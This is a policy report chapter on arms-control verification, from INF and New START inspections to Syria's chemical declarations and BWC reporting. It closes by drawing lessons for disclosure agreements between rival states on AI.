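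The US Senate never voted on the SALT II treaty. President Carter asked it to wait after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and each government said it would observe the limits as long as the other did. In 1984 and 1985 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking that commitment, and in May 1986 he stopped using the limits to guide decisions about American forces.

### Opening the bases

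Nineteen months later Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years, and a dispute over their number had helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in principle within a few months, along with a data exchange. It did so because Gorbachev had decided that he wanted the treaty more than secrecy, not because missile bases had become easier to inspect.

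Unlike SALT II's declarations, the INF declarations gave the locations of weapons and equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (1987) begins with definitions and covers missiles, launchers and support equipment as of November 1, 1987. It lists each entry under a named site, so an inspector can go to a base that is supposed to have nine launchers and count them, which would not be possible with only a national total.

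Each side had 60 days from July 1, 1988, to check the other's starting figures. American teams of ten carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31. Together they recorded 7,681 declared items, according to the Federation of American Scientists. One American team also visited six sites where the Soviet Union was to destroy its missiles. It picked one missile of each type at random, with a launcher and a piece of equipment, and measured them without relying on the declared dimensions. Later inspectors used those measurements to tell banned missiles from permitted ones.

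Inspectors named the site only after landing. They had up to 24 hours to do so, and the hosts then had nine hours to take them there, which left little time to hide a large missile and every trace of its crew. The inspection could last up to 24 hours. After the first 60 days, each side could make 20 of these short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and ten a year for the last five. The parties also updated their data every six months and notified each other when they moved or destroyed missiles.

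Early estimates were that inspections under the INF Treaty would require up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year on the American side alone, according to an official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019). The treaty led to the destruction of 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet (Atomic Archive, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). In the years after the Soviet Union broke up, the American inspection agency reported that it had made 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams, in a record that the Federation of American Scientists preserves.

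The arrangement continued even after the Soviet Union dissolved. Six of the new states had INF sites on their territory, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), a research project. Four of them, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine, divided the inspections of American sites among themselves and continued to exchange notifications.

### The factory at Votkinsk

Inspecting bases would not reveal a missile that went straight from the factory to a hiding place. The INF Treaty therefore let each side keep up to 30 monitors, day and night, at one plant in the other's country for at least three years and at most 13. Soviet monitors went to a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, and American monitors went to Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, the most important missile the treaty banned.

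The Votkinsk plant was still making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the INF Treaty allowed. Its first stage looked much like the SS-20's, and both missiles left the factory inside a closed canister. The American monitors could measure any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 and could have a canister opened eight times a year. They also had a machine for X-raying canisters. In March 1990 the plant shipped several missiles without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides were still arguing over how to operate the machine. They settled the argument, but the dispute showed how much a right to inspect can depend on small technical arrangements.

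A base inspection shows whether the missiles on a declared list are there. Monitors at the gate of the only factory that makes a type of missile can also check whether the list is complete, because their count gives the number that should be on it. This works only for factories both sides know about.

INF's inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years. From at least 2013 until it left the treaty in 2019, the United States complained that Russia was violating its terms, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The complaint concerned a cruise missile called the 9M729, which Russia said had too short a range for the treaty to cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) records that the United States gave Russia the names of the companies that made the missile and the coordinates of its tests. This evidence came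 from American intelligence. The treaty's data exchanges could not have revealed the missile, because Russia either did not think or did not admit that the treaty covered it.

In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) blame the collapse partly on the two governments' failure to make full use of the treaty's private commission for settling such disputes. They argue that positions harden once an accusation is public. They may be right, but a commission can't do much if one side has decided to keep the missile.

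### Following each missile

START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Its inspection rules alone ran to 74 pages. The parties sent each other about a hundred kinds of notification, according to the Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness*. New START replaced it in 2011 with a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads and simpler inspections.

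| | INF | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1988–2019 | 1994–2009 | 2011–2026 |
| Full data update | Every six months | Every six months | Every six months |
| Individual serial numbers | Not required | Mobile land-based missiles | All missiles and heavy bombers covered |
| Warheads | Not counted | A fixed number for each missile type | The actual number on each missile |
| Routine inspections a year for each side | 20, later 15, then 10 | Up to 15 of declared data and 10 of warheads | Up to 18 |
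| Factory monitors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missile test data | None | Almost every test | Up to five tests a year |

Treaty negotiators again had to choose between accurate warhead counts and counts they could verify. Under START I, each type of missile counted as carrying a fixed number of warheads, which the parties listed in a memorandum. A missile listed at ten counted as ten even if it carried six. According to the treaty text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a launch canister also counted as containing a missile from the time it left the loading plant until the missile was fired or removed. Inspectors could therefore keep the count without opening every canister.

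New START counted the warheads on each missile, which is more accurate but requires inspections. But it counted each bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 could carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. A country with a total of 1,550 under the treaty could therefore have many more weapons available in a war. This rule did little harm between the two governments because both understood it, but it could easily mislead newspaper readers.

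Mayhew and colleagues describe the principle behind these systems as tracking each weapon from its entry into the accounts until its owner destroys or converts it. Suppose that Russia builds a new mobile missile at Votkinsk in 2015 and gives it the serial number 204. Under New START, the United States would follow it like this:

1. At least 48 hours before the missile leaves the factory, Russia notifies the United States that it is coming out.
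2. When it reaches its base and goes onto a launcher, Russia reports the change within five days.
3. The next six-monthly exchange lists number 204 at that base.
4. The United States announces an inspection at least 32 hours ahead, but names the base only after its team has landed in Russia. The base then has to stop moving its missiles.
5. On arrival, Russian officers tell the team how many warheads are on each missile at the base. They say that number 204 has four.
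6. The team chooses number 204. The Russians open its nose with covers over the warheads, and the Americans count the objects underneath and compare the total with the four they were told about.

The order of the last two steps makes the declaration informative. The officers must commit to a figure for every missile before they know which one the team will choose, so they can't prepare a single missile to match its figure and misstate the rest. The covers hide the warheads' shape, which would reveal details of their design and isn't needed to count them.

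One visit checks only one missile, so the system depends on sampling. If a tenth of a large force carried extra warheads and inspectors looked at ten missiles chosen at random in a year, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^10). If only one missile in a hundred carried them, the chance would be less than 10%. Inspectors would probably miss a handful of extra warheads, but a government planning to cheat on a scale that mattered militarily would have to expect to be caught within a few years.

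New START dropped the permanent monitors at Votkinsk, who had stayed under START I until it expired in December 2009. By then, Russia was the only party still hosting foreign monitors at a missile factory, and it wanted them removed. Serial numbers and the 48-hour warnings before a missile left the factory partly replaced the monitors. American intelligence could use the warnings to decide when to look, and a missile with an unlisted serial number, or none, would have been evidence of cheating. But the warnings depended on Russia to report departures that the monitors had seen for themselves.

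New START's simpler rules were still hard to negotiate. PIR Center (2021), a Russian research institute that studied the talks through leaked American cables, sees the length of the treaty's protocol as a sign of how much work went into it.

### Sharing raw test data

A missile on a test flight radios back measurements, called telemetry, of its acceleration, engine performance, stage separation and warhead release. Engineers use telemetry to find out what went wrong. A foreign analyst can use it to estimate how heavy a load the missile can carry and how many warheads it is designed to release, neither of which is visible when the missile is in a silo.

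The United States and the Soviet Union had long intercepted telemetry from each other's missile tests using ships, aircraft and ground stations. To protect this monitoring, SALT II banned the denial of telemetry through encryption "whenever such denial would have impeded verification", in the words of the Federation of American Scientists. Only the side that encrypted the data knew what it contained, so the other side had no good way to show that the data was needed for verification. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule in the 1980s and never got a satisfactory answer.

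START I left little to judgement. It banned encryption and jamming in nearly all tests and required each side to hand over recordings after every flight of a long-range missile. Each side also had to supply the information needed to interpret them, because unlabelled numbers are nearly useless to someone who doesn't know which channel measures fuel pressure. With the recordings, American engineers could work out how much weight a missile carried instead of relying on a Soviet, and later Russian, declaration. They could also check what their own listening stations had picked up.

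Verifying START I required telemetry because the treaty limited the total load that each side's missiles could carry and gave each missile type a fixed number of warheads. New START did neither, and its inspectors counted warheads directly, so verification no longer depended on telemetry. Russia also had reasons to want less sharing. It was testing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones, so an equal duty to share would have revealed much more about Russian engineering. Russian officials also feared that the data would help American missile defences.

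Under the compromise, the two sides exchanged data on up to five launches a year, with the same number from each side. Each country chose which of its own launches to share. This provides much weaker evidence of what a new missile can do than START I's rule did, because a government can share data from five routine flights and withhold data from a more revealing one. The exchange mainly promoted general openness, and it preserved the habit of sharing and the technical arrangements in case a later treaty needed them.

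### Europe's annual exchange

Since 1990, states have exchanged data on their conventional forces under the Vienna Document, which now covers the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It grew out of the Stockholm Document of 1986, which let small teams inspect large military exercises and led to only five inspections in its first year, according to Harahan.

Every December, each state tells all the others how its land and air forces are organised, down to the level of a brigade or regiment. It also gives their locations, peacetime strength, main weapons and plans for new equipment. Other states can visit a unit to check whether it matches its entry. Each state must also accept up to three inspections a year of a chosen area. It must give 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 9,000 troops, and invite observers if at least 13,000 take part.

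The Vienna Document provides far more information than negotiators at the Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks would have expected. But it sets no ceiling on forces, so a government could build up its army and still comply by reporting the buildup accurately. The document is meant to make preparations for a surprise attack hard to disguise, and how well it does so depends heavily on the thresholds above which states must report military activities.

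Russia found ways around the Vienna Document's rules. It held large exercises without warning the troops in advance, which are exempt from the document's requirement of 42 days' notice. For the Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops, just below the level that requires observers. Several Western governments believed the real number was several times higher, partly because they counted simultaneous exercises elsewhere as part of Zapad. As in the MBFR talks, even an honest total depended on which forces were counted, but this time one side had chosen its definition knowing the number it had to stay under.

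The states last revised the Vienna Document in 2011. Western governments wanted lower thresholds and more inspections, but Russia refused to discuss them while relations were so bad. In February 2022, Russia's neighbours used the document's procedure to ask about the troops on Ukraine's border. Russia gave no satisfactory explanation and then invaded. The questions were still useful because Russia's refusal to answer was public, and other governments could draw their own conclusions. Since the invasion, Russia has largely stopped taking part in the exchange and inspections, so the other members now get little information through the document about the army that concerns them most.

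### After New START

New START kept working after much of the Vienna Document had stopped working. By February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under the treaty and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, nearly six a day. Both countries had used almost their full allowance of inspections until March 2020, when the pandemic halted inspections.

The inspections never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred American teams, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working in the United States. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the limits but stopped sending data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and over the next few months withheld its own data, notifications and telemetry in return.

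The New START measures that needed Russia's permission stopped when Russia withdrew it, and the United States then stopped sending data it could have kept sending on its own. No serial number or counting rule had failed. Good design had determined how much the exchange revealed while it lasted, but had little effect on how long it lasted. The last complete figures, for September 2022, gave Russia 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420. After that, the US State Department could no longer certify that Russia was under the limit of 1,550, although it did not report any large breach. Because Russia had been only one warhead below the limit, even a small increase would have put it over, and nobody outside Russia could be sure whether that had happened.

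New START expired on February 5, 2026, with nothing to replace it. Each country can still photograph the other's silos, submarine ports and bomber bases, and track its missile tests by radar. A separate 1988 agreement to give notice of long-range missile launches did not depend on the treaty. Analysts can also still use the old declarations, which show where each missile was a few years ago, to look for changes. But the declarations become less reliable with each missile that either side builds, moves or retires.

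Satellites can't count the warheads under a missile's closed nose cone, yet the fastest way for the United States or Russia to expand its deployed arsenal is to add stored warheads to missiles it already has. New START prohibited both countries from interfering with each other's satellites or hiding weapons from them. That ban expired with the treaty, so even the evidence each side gathers for itself now depends partly on what the other chooses to leave in view.

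## Declarations to international bodies

The United States and Russia could check each other's missile declarations with their own satellites, radars and spies. Most governments have nothing comparable, and the members of a 190-member treaty can't all inspect each other. Members of such treaties usually send their declarations to an international body instead. Some bodies have inspectors who can visit a site and take samples, while others only collect the declarations and pass them on.

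A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it contains everything it should. An inspector can test whether it is correct by comparing it with what is at the site. Testing whether it is complete is much harder, because the inspector can't tell from the declaration where to look for what its author left out.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). It requires all other member states to place all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities under IAEA safeguards. These states declare their material and facilities to the IAEA. Inspectors then measure the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras that show whether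 anyone has moved it.

Suppose a country declares 100 kilograms of enriched uranium at a research reactor. Inspectors weigh it, test a sample and seal the store. If they return six months later and find the seal unbroken and the weight unchanged, they can be confident that the declaration is correct, but these checks don't show whether the country has a second store elsewhere.

In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the IAEA visited regularly. Mayhew and colleagues explain that safeguards had in practice concentrated on declared material in declared facilities. The inspectors had checked these properly, but such checks were the wrong way to detect work that Iraq had not declared.

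The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can accept on top of its basic safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including work that involves no nuclear material, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Inspectors can also go to places outside the declared facilities. The protocol simplifies inspectors' visas too, because a government could otherwise delay an inspection by delaying a visa.

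These extra reports let inspectors check declarations against one another. If a country makes a thousand centrifuges and declares none in operation, inspectors can ask where they went. To hide a weapons programme, a government would have to keep its mining, manufacturing, enrichment and waste figures consistent with a false story, which is harder than leaving one building off a list. Inspectors still can't prove that a declaration is complete, but they have more chances to notice omissions.

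Outsiders sometimes notice violations before inspectors do. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran, which had no Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA investigated and found that Iran had broken its obligations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its nuclear weapons voluntarily and then had to convince everyone else that it had declared the whole programme. It gave the IAEA access "any time, anywhere", and inspectors reconstructed the programme's history to check that they had accounted for all the weapons work. This is about as close as inspectors have come to establishing that a declaration is complete, and they needed a government that wanted them to succeed.

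### How Syria's chemical declaration kept growing

Until December 2024, Syria's government did not want chemical weapons inspectors to succeed. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,100 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Members must declare their chemical weapons and the factories that made them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks each declaration and verifies that the member destroys everything on it.

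President Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the declared toxic agents and their ingredients, and by July 2018 it had verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. It was true but very misleading to say that Syria had destroyed 100% of its declared stockpile, because Assad's government had chosen what to declare.

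The OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a review of the first ten years, describes how staff found gaps and contradictions early on, while going through Syria's papers. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to resolve them. The team asked for the original records behind the declaration, and Syria often replied that they did not exist or that it couldn't obtain them.

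So the team had to gather its own evidence. According to the OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*, it held more than 150 technical meetings, conducted more than 70 interviews with people involved in the programme, made more than 40 site visits and collected more than 160 samples. It also obtained more than 100 documents from the government.

In two cases, inspectors examining items Syria had declared found evidence of something it had not declared. Syria said it had never used one of its declared production facilities to make chemical weapons. The inspectors reviewed the material they had gathered since 2014 and concluded that nerve agents had been produced or loaded into weapons there, as UN Geneva (2021) reported. In late 2020 they sampled several large containers and found a chemical warfare agent that Syria had never declared producing. The OPCW found Syria's explanation insufficient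 to account for the results, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021).

Syria had amended its chemical weapons declaration 17 times by September 2023. The amendments and related admissions added a production facility, four research sites, work on five more warfare agents and several thousand munitions. By the time Assad fell, there had been 20 amendments, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

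A government may amend its declaration many times because it is honestly correcting mistakes, or because it is admitting only what inspectors can already prove. The OPCW credits the amendments to its own staff's work, which fits the second explanation much better. Syria's forces also kept using chemical weapons after the government had supposedly given them all up. OPCW investigators attributed five attacks in 2017 and 2018 to those forces, and each attack was evidence that the declaration was incomplete.

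The Syrian government could still slow the inspectors down. From April 2021 it refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and the regular consultations stopped after 24 rounds. That month the convention's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The suspension had no visible effect on the declaration while Assad was in power.

### What the inspectors found after Assad

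The new government opened the sites and archives. By May 2026 the OPCW had learned of more than 100 places that might have been part of the programme, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that its teams had visited more than 20 of these places and thought at least four might belong on the declaration. If those visits were typical, about 20 of the 100 would belong on it. That estimate is probably too high, because inspectors tend to visit the most suspicious places first, but even 10 would be a serious omission from a list of 26.

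That May, a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the cache included rockets of the type used at Ghouta. On June 15 Syria amended its declaration again. *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* (Arab News) reports that the amendment added a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs.

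In September the UN ambassador of Russia, Assad's longtime ally, accused the OPCW of politicising the case and dragging it out for more than a decade in search of "so-called concealed elements", The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reported. Syria's present government does have a motive to blame its predecessor. But inspectors found the munitions themselves, and laboratories chosen by the OPCW identified warfare agents in barrels buried in the ground, so it is hard to argue that the concealed elements were imaginary.

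The number of open issues hardly shows this progress. In September 2023, the OPCW had yet to resolve 20 of the 24 issues it had raised. In May 2026, it had yet to resolve 19 of 26. Between those dates, inspectors closed three issues and opened two, while a government that had refused visas was replaced by one that handed over its archives.

In July 2026 the OPCW's members restored Syria's rights, although it had not resolved every issue, the condition they set in 2021. They had first allowed the organisation's Executive Council to judge Syria by its progress instead. The OPCW said the new government had "taken concrete steps to cooperate", according to Al-Monitor (2026). Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, stresses that the decision does not accept the declaration as complete and that the exception applies only to Syria.

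The exception was sensible because, under the old condition, a cooperative government could have stayed suspended for years over records its predecessor had burned. Syria's envoy to the OPCW has said he doesn't believe a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible. Israeli air strikes hit some of the weapons sites, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo.

Thirteen years after Syria first declared its chemical weapons, nobody yet knows how much the declaration left out. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* cites the Syrian foreign minister as saying that the country had handed over more than 100,000 documents by October. In late November SANA, the Syrian state news agency, quoted the OPCW's director-general as saying that a team had just found more equipment, probably connected with making or using chemical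 weapons.

### Biological reports that nobody has to check

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. It also has no international organisation, only a support unit that its members recently agreed to expand from three people to four. In place of inspections, the members agreed in 1986 to send each other annual reports to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

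The reports cover high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, publications, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. A government can tick "Nothing to declare" or "Nothing new to declare" for each topic on the forms' cover page. Members last changed the forms substantively in 2011. For *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 experts on the system, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations.

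Fewer than half of the Biological Weapons Convention's members reported in any year before 2021. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) shows that participation has risen since 2017, to 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. Another 108 had arrived by September 12, 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). The convention had 189 members by then, so the record of 113 represents about 60% of the membership.

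More reports don't necessarily mean more information. People have doubted the reports' accuracy and completeness since the system began, and no official body is responsible for summarising or checking them. Each government can read all of the reports, but Shearer and colleagues found it unclear whether governments do. In 2023 only 31 of 104 reports were public, so outside researchers could study reports from about one member in six.

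A government that fills in the forms carefully therefore gets little in return. Its report may go unread, and nobody will point out that a neighbour's is empty. Members have responded mainly by making the forms easier to submit. An electronic platform opened in 2024, and Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach in which a government begins with whichever forms it can complete. CBW Events notes that simpler forms may bring in more reports but less informative ones, while more demanding forms may bring in fewer reports.

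CBW Events describes broad agreement that the reports don't contain enough detail to judge whether a state is obeying the convention. This is the main problem, and it would remain even if every state submitted reports. Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while it belonged to the convention, and that the world found out from defectors. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992, on the form for past programmes, but by then other governments already suspected most of what it disclosed.

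The reports can be useful to the governments that file them. To complete the forms, a foreign ministry has to ask the health, farming and defence ministries what their laboratories are doing, and officials may discover work that nobody at the centre knew about. A government that wants this information can benefit even if nobody else reads the report.

### Two accounts of the same arms sale

The UN Register of Conventional Arms also relies on voluntary reports, but one government's report can be checked against another's. The General Assembly created it in December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had drawn attention to how many weapons Iraq had bought. Each year governments report how many tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships and missiles they exported and imported. Every sale should therefore appear in both the seller's report and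 the buyer's.

The two figures often differ, usually for mundane reasons. If a country ships 30 armoured vehicles in December and they arrive in January, the seller counts 30 for the first year and the buyer counts none. Or the seller may class them as armoured combat vehicles while the buyer leaves them out because they have no guns. Governments apply their own definitions of a transfer, so a mismatch is worth asking about but is only weak evidence that anyone lied. The Vienna negotiators had the same problem counting soldiers.

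Double reporting is still an easy way to find omissions, because a seller's report can reveal a purchase that the buyer didn't report. But the check weakens quickly as governments drop out. Participation peaked at more than 120 governments in the early 2000s and had fallen to a few dozen by the late 2010s. If half of all buyers and half of all sellers report, independently of one another, 75% of sales appear at least once, and 25% appear twice and can be cross-checked. If only a quarter of each group report, those shares fall to 44% and 6%.

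The Register covers more of the trade than the number of participants suggests, because a few large exporters account for most of the trade and several of them report regularly. Many of the governments that dropped out had been submitting empty forms. The number of participants is also a poor guide to the quality of the biological reports.

### Asking the nuclear powers for a standard form

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons open their nuclear industries to inspectors, while the five nuclear-weapon states have no matching duty to declare their arsenals. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, the members agreed on an action plan to narrow this gap. Action 21 encouraged the five to agree "as soon as possible" on a standard reporting form and on how often to report. It also invited the UN Secretary-General to set up a public collection of the reports.

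This is the closest precedent for negotiating a transparency benchmark. Rivals with secrets to protect had to agree on what each would disclose publicly, and the audience that most wanted the information had none of its own to offer in return.

In 2012 the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states that included Japan, Australia, Germany and Mexico, proposed a draft form. It had entries for the number and types of warheads, whether they were deployed, the missiles and aircraft that carried them, the amount of material produced for weapons, and steps to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in defence policy. Most of the answers would have been numbers, so readers could have compared states with each other and followed changes in each state over time.

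The five nuclear-weapon states instead negotiated a common framework among themselves, and in 2014 each submitted a national report with shared headings. Each state decided what to disclose under those headings. The United States reported a total stockpile of 4,804 warheads as of September 2013. Britain and France gave ceilings or approximate totals, while Russia and China gave no total.

The wording of Action 21 made some of this predictable. It only "encouraged" the five to agree, and they were to provide information "voluntarily" and "without prejudice to national security". Any of them could cite one of those phrases to decline any question. They also had different things to lose. The United States and Russia had already exchanged detailed figures under New START. China had a much smaller arsenal, and had long argued that a clear statement of intentions matters more than a count of weapons.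 If other countries aren't sure how many warheads China has, they can't be sure of destroying them all in a first strike, so the same reporting form could demand much more from China than from the United States or Russia.

The shared headings let a reader see at once where a state had written three pages and where it had written a sentence. But a company could just as easily fill in a heading called "Elicitation" with an uninformative sentence. STREAM addresses this by setting a minimum answer for each criterion, which the nuclear powers never agreed to do.

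Progress on disclosure was also uneven. The United States stopped publishing its stockpile figure for a time under the first Trump administration and resumed in 2021. Britain raised its warhead ceiling that year and said it would stop publishing figures for its operational stockpile. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document, for reasons that had little to do with reporting. So as the 2026 conference approached, sixteen years after Action 21, the non-nuclear states were still asking for a reporting form that included numbers.

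Non-nuclear states could have scored the 2014 reports against their own draft without anyone's permission. They could not have made China supply a figure, but the Foundation Model Transparency Index shows that some institutions disclose more when an outsider grades them. Grading is much less certain to work on a nuclear power, because it has no customers to lose.

### A score for arms-export reports

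The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, publishes a Trade Transparency Barometer that scores the main exporters of small arms and ammunition out of 25 points for transparency. It draws on governments' export reports and the figures they send to the UN.

| What the Barometer scores | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Timeliness | 1.5 |
| Access and consistency | 2 |
| Clarity | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 6.5 |
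| Deliveries | 4 |
| Licences granted | 4 |
| Licences refused | 2 |

Weighting the questions makes more sense than giving each one point. A government earns at most 1.5 points for publishing promptly, but up to 10 for reporting what it delivered and what it allowed or refused to sell. The points for refusals are especially well chosen. To judge whether a government's policy has any effect, readers need to know which sales it turned down, and a list of approved sales shows only where the weapons went. A government that omitted both refusals and deliveries could score at most 19, even if it reported everything else perfectly.

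Switzerland has often ranked at or near the top, with around 20 points, while Iran and North Korea have scored zero. This range is wide enough to be useful, and because the criteria stay similar between editions, a government can see which ones it lost points on.

The Barometer doesn't measure whether the reports are true. A government could score well by promptly reporting detailed but invented deliveries, at least until somebody compared them with the buyers' figures. The Survey's weights are also debatable. Someone who mainly wanted to know whether weapons were reaching a war zone might give deliveries half of all the points.

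### A score for whole agreements

A newer instrument scores the rules of a treaty instead of the reports that states make. In April 2026 about 60 arms-control specialists and students spent two days working with the treaty databases of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. One team built a score from 0 to 100 for how intensively an agreement provides for verification and applied it to 31 agreements. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, describe six variables:

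- how many verification mechanisms the agreement has (weight 2.0)
- how deep the inspectors' access goes (2.0)
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them (1.5)
- how many stages of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover (1.5)
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement provides for satellites and other national means of monitoring

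The last two count for less, because the team sees them as supporting structure that doesn't directly verify anything.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies, which allowed observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

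The order is believable because it puts the missile treaties, with their inspections and serial numbers, far above a convention that has no inspectors. But scoring to two decimal places is too precise, since the team picked the weights in a two-day exercise and other reasonable people would have picked different ones. For instance, START I's inspectors worked for the two parties, so a reader who cared most about independent inspectors would probably give it a lower score. The team anticipated this and built an interactive version in which users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes. This is a good feature for any index to copy, because a ranking that holds under most choices of weights deserves more trust than one that depends on a single set.

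The team examined whether governments design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons and found that on average they do, with agreements on high-risk weapons scoring 13.97 points higher than those on low-risk ones. But START I and the Biological Weapons Convention are almost 40 points apart, even though both deal with weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people. The team attributes this gap to political conditions. Washington and Moscow could each demand as much from the other as they gave, while agreements with many members tend to have weaker verification. The history of the missile treaties supports this explanation, but the score can't confirm it because none of its six variables measures political conditions.

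Applying its findings to AI, the team also thinks governments could require reports on the most capable models, and checks triggered by particular events, much more easily than deep access to systems and training data. The biological reports show the risk of settling for the easier measures. Members have submitted them for almost four decades without ever gaining a reliable way to find out whether another member was cheating.

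The score measures what an agreement allows, not whether anyone uses those rights. New START would score 56.84 both in 2019, when inspectors were visiting bases, and in 2024, when Russia was refusing to let them in, because its text was the same. The Chemical Weapons Convention had the same inspection rules before and after Assad fell, yet inspectors learned far more in the 18 months after he left than in the three years before. A benchmark that scored the rules for AI disclosures would therefore need a second score, updated every year, for what inspectors had asked to see and what they had been shown.

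## What rival states could disclose about AI

No two rival states publicly exchange data on their AI systems the way Washington and Moscow exchanged lists of missiles. The case for such an exchange rests on analogies with older weapons and on disclosure schemes that nobody has tried. How useful these are depends on whether disclosing a data center is more like disclosing a battleship, a missile silo or a vaccine factory.

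### Why arms control is rare

An arms race costs both sides money they could save by agreeing to stop, yet governments seldom agree. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments refuse because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack it. Fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, they argue, because a government can calm that fear by letting inspectors see enough.

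In their mathematical model, one country might arm in secret while another watches. The watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating doesn't pay. But the inspections must not teach the watcher so much that it would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a country has no reason to cheat if:

> [s + d × (1 − s)] × value of the agreement ≥ s × gain from success − cost of trying

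Here s is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and d is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. The cheater loses the agreement's benefits if it is caught, and also if it succeeds, because in the model everyone learns of a finished weapon immediately.

Suppose a secret effort has a 20% chance of success, success is worth 40 points, trying subtracts 1 point, and the agreement is worth 10. The watcher must then detect at least 62.5% of unfinished efforts. If success were worth 45 points, it would have to detect 75%. If satellites and spies can detect only 40%, inspectors have to make up the difference. If inspections that thorough would also show the watcher how to win a war, no agreement is possible. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why people who expect a lead in AI to be decisive should also expect demands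 for very close inspection.

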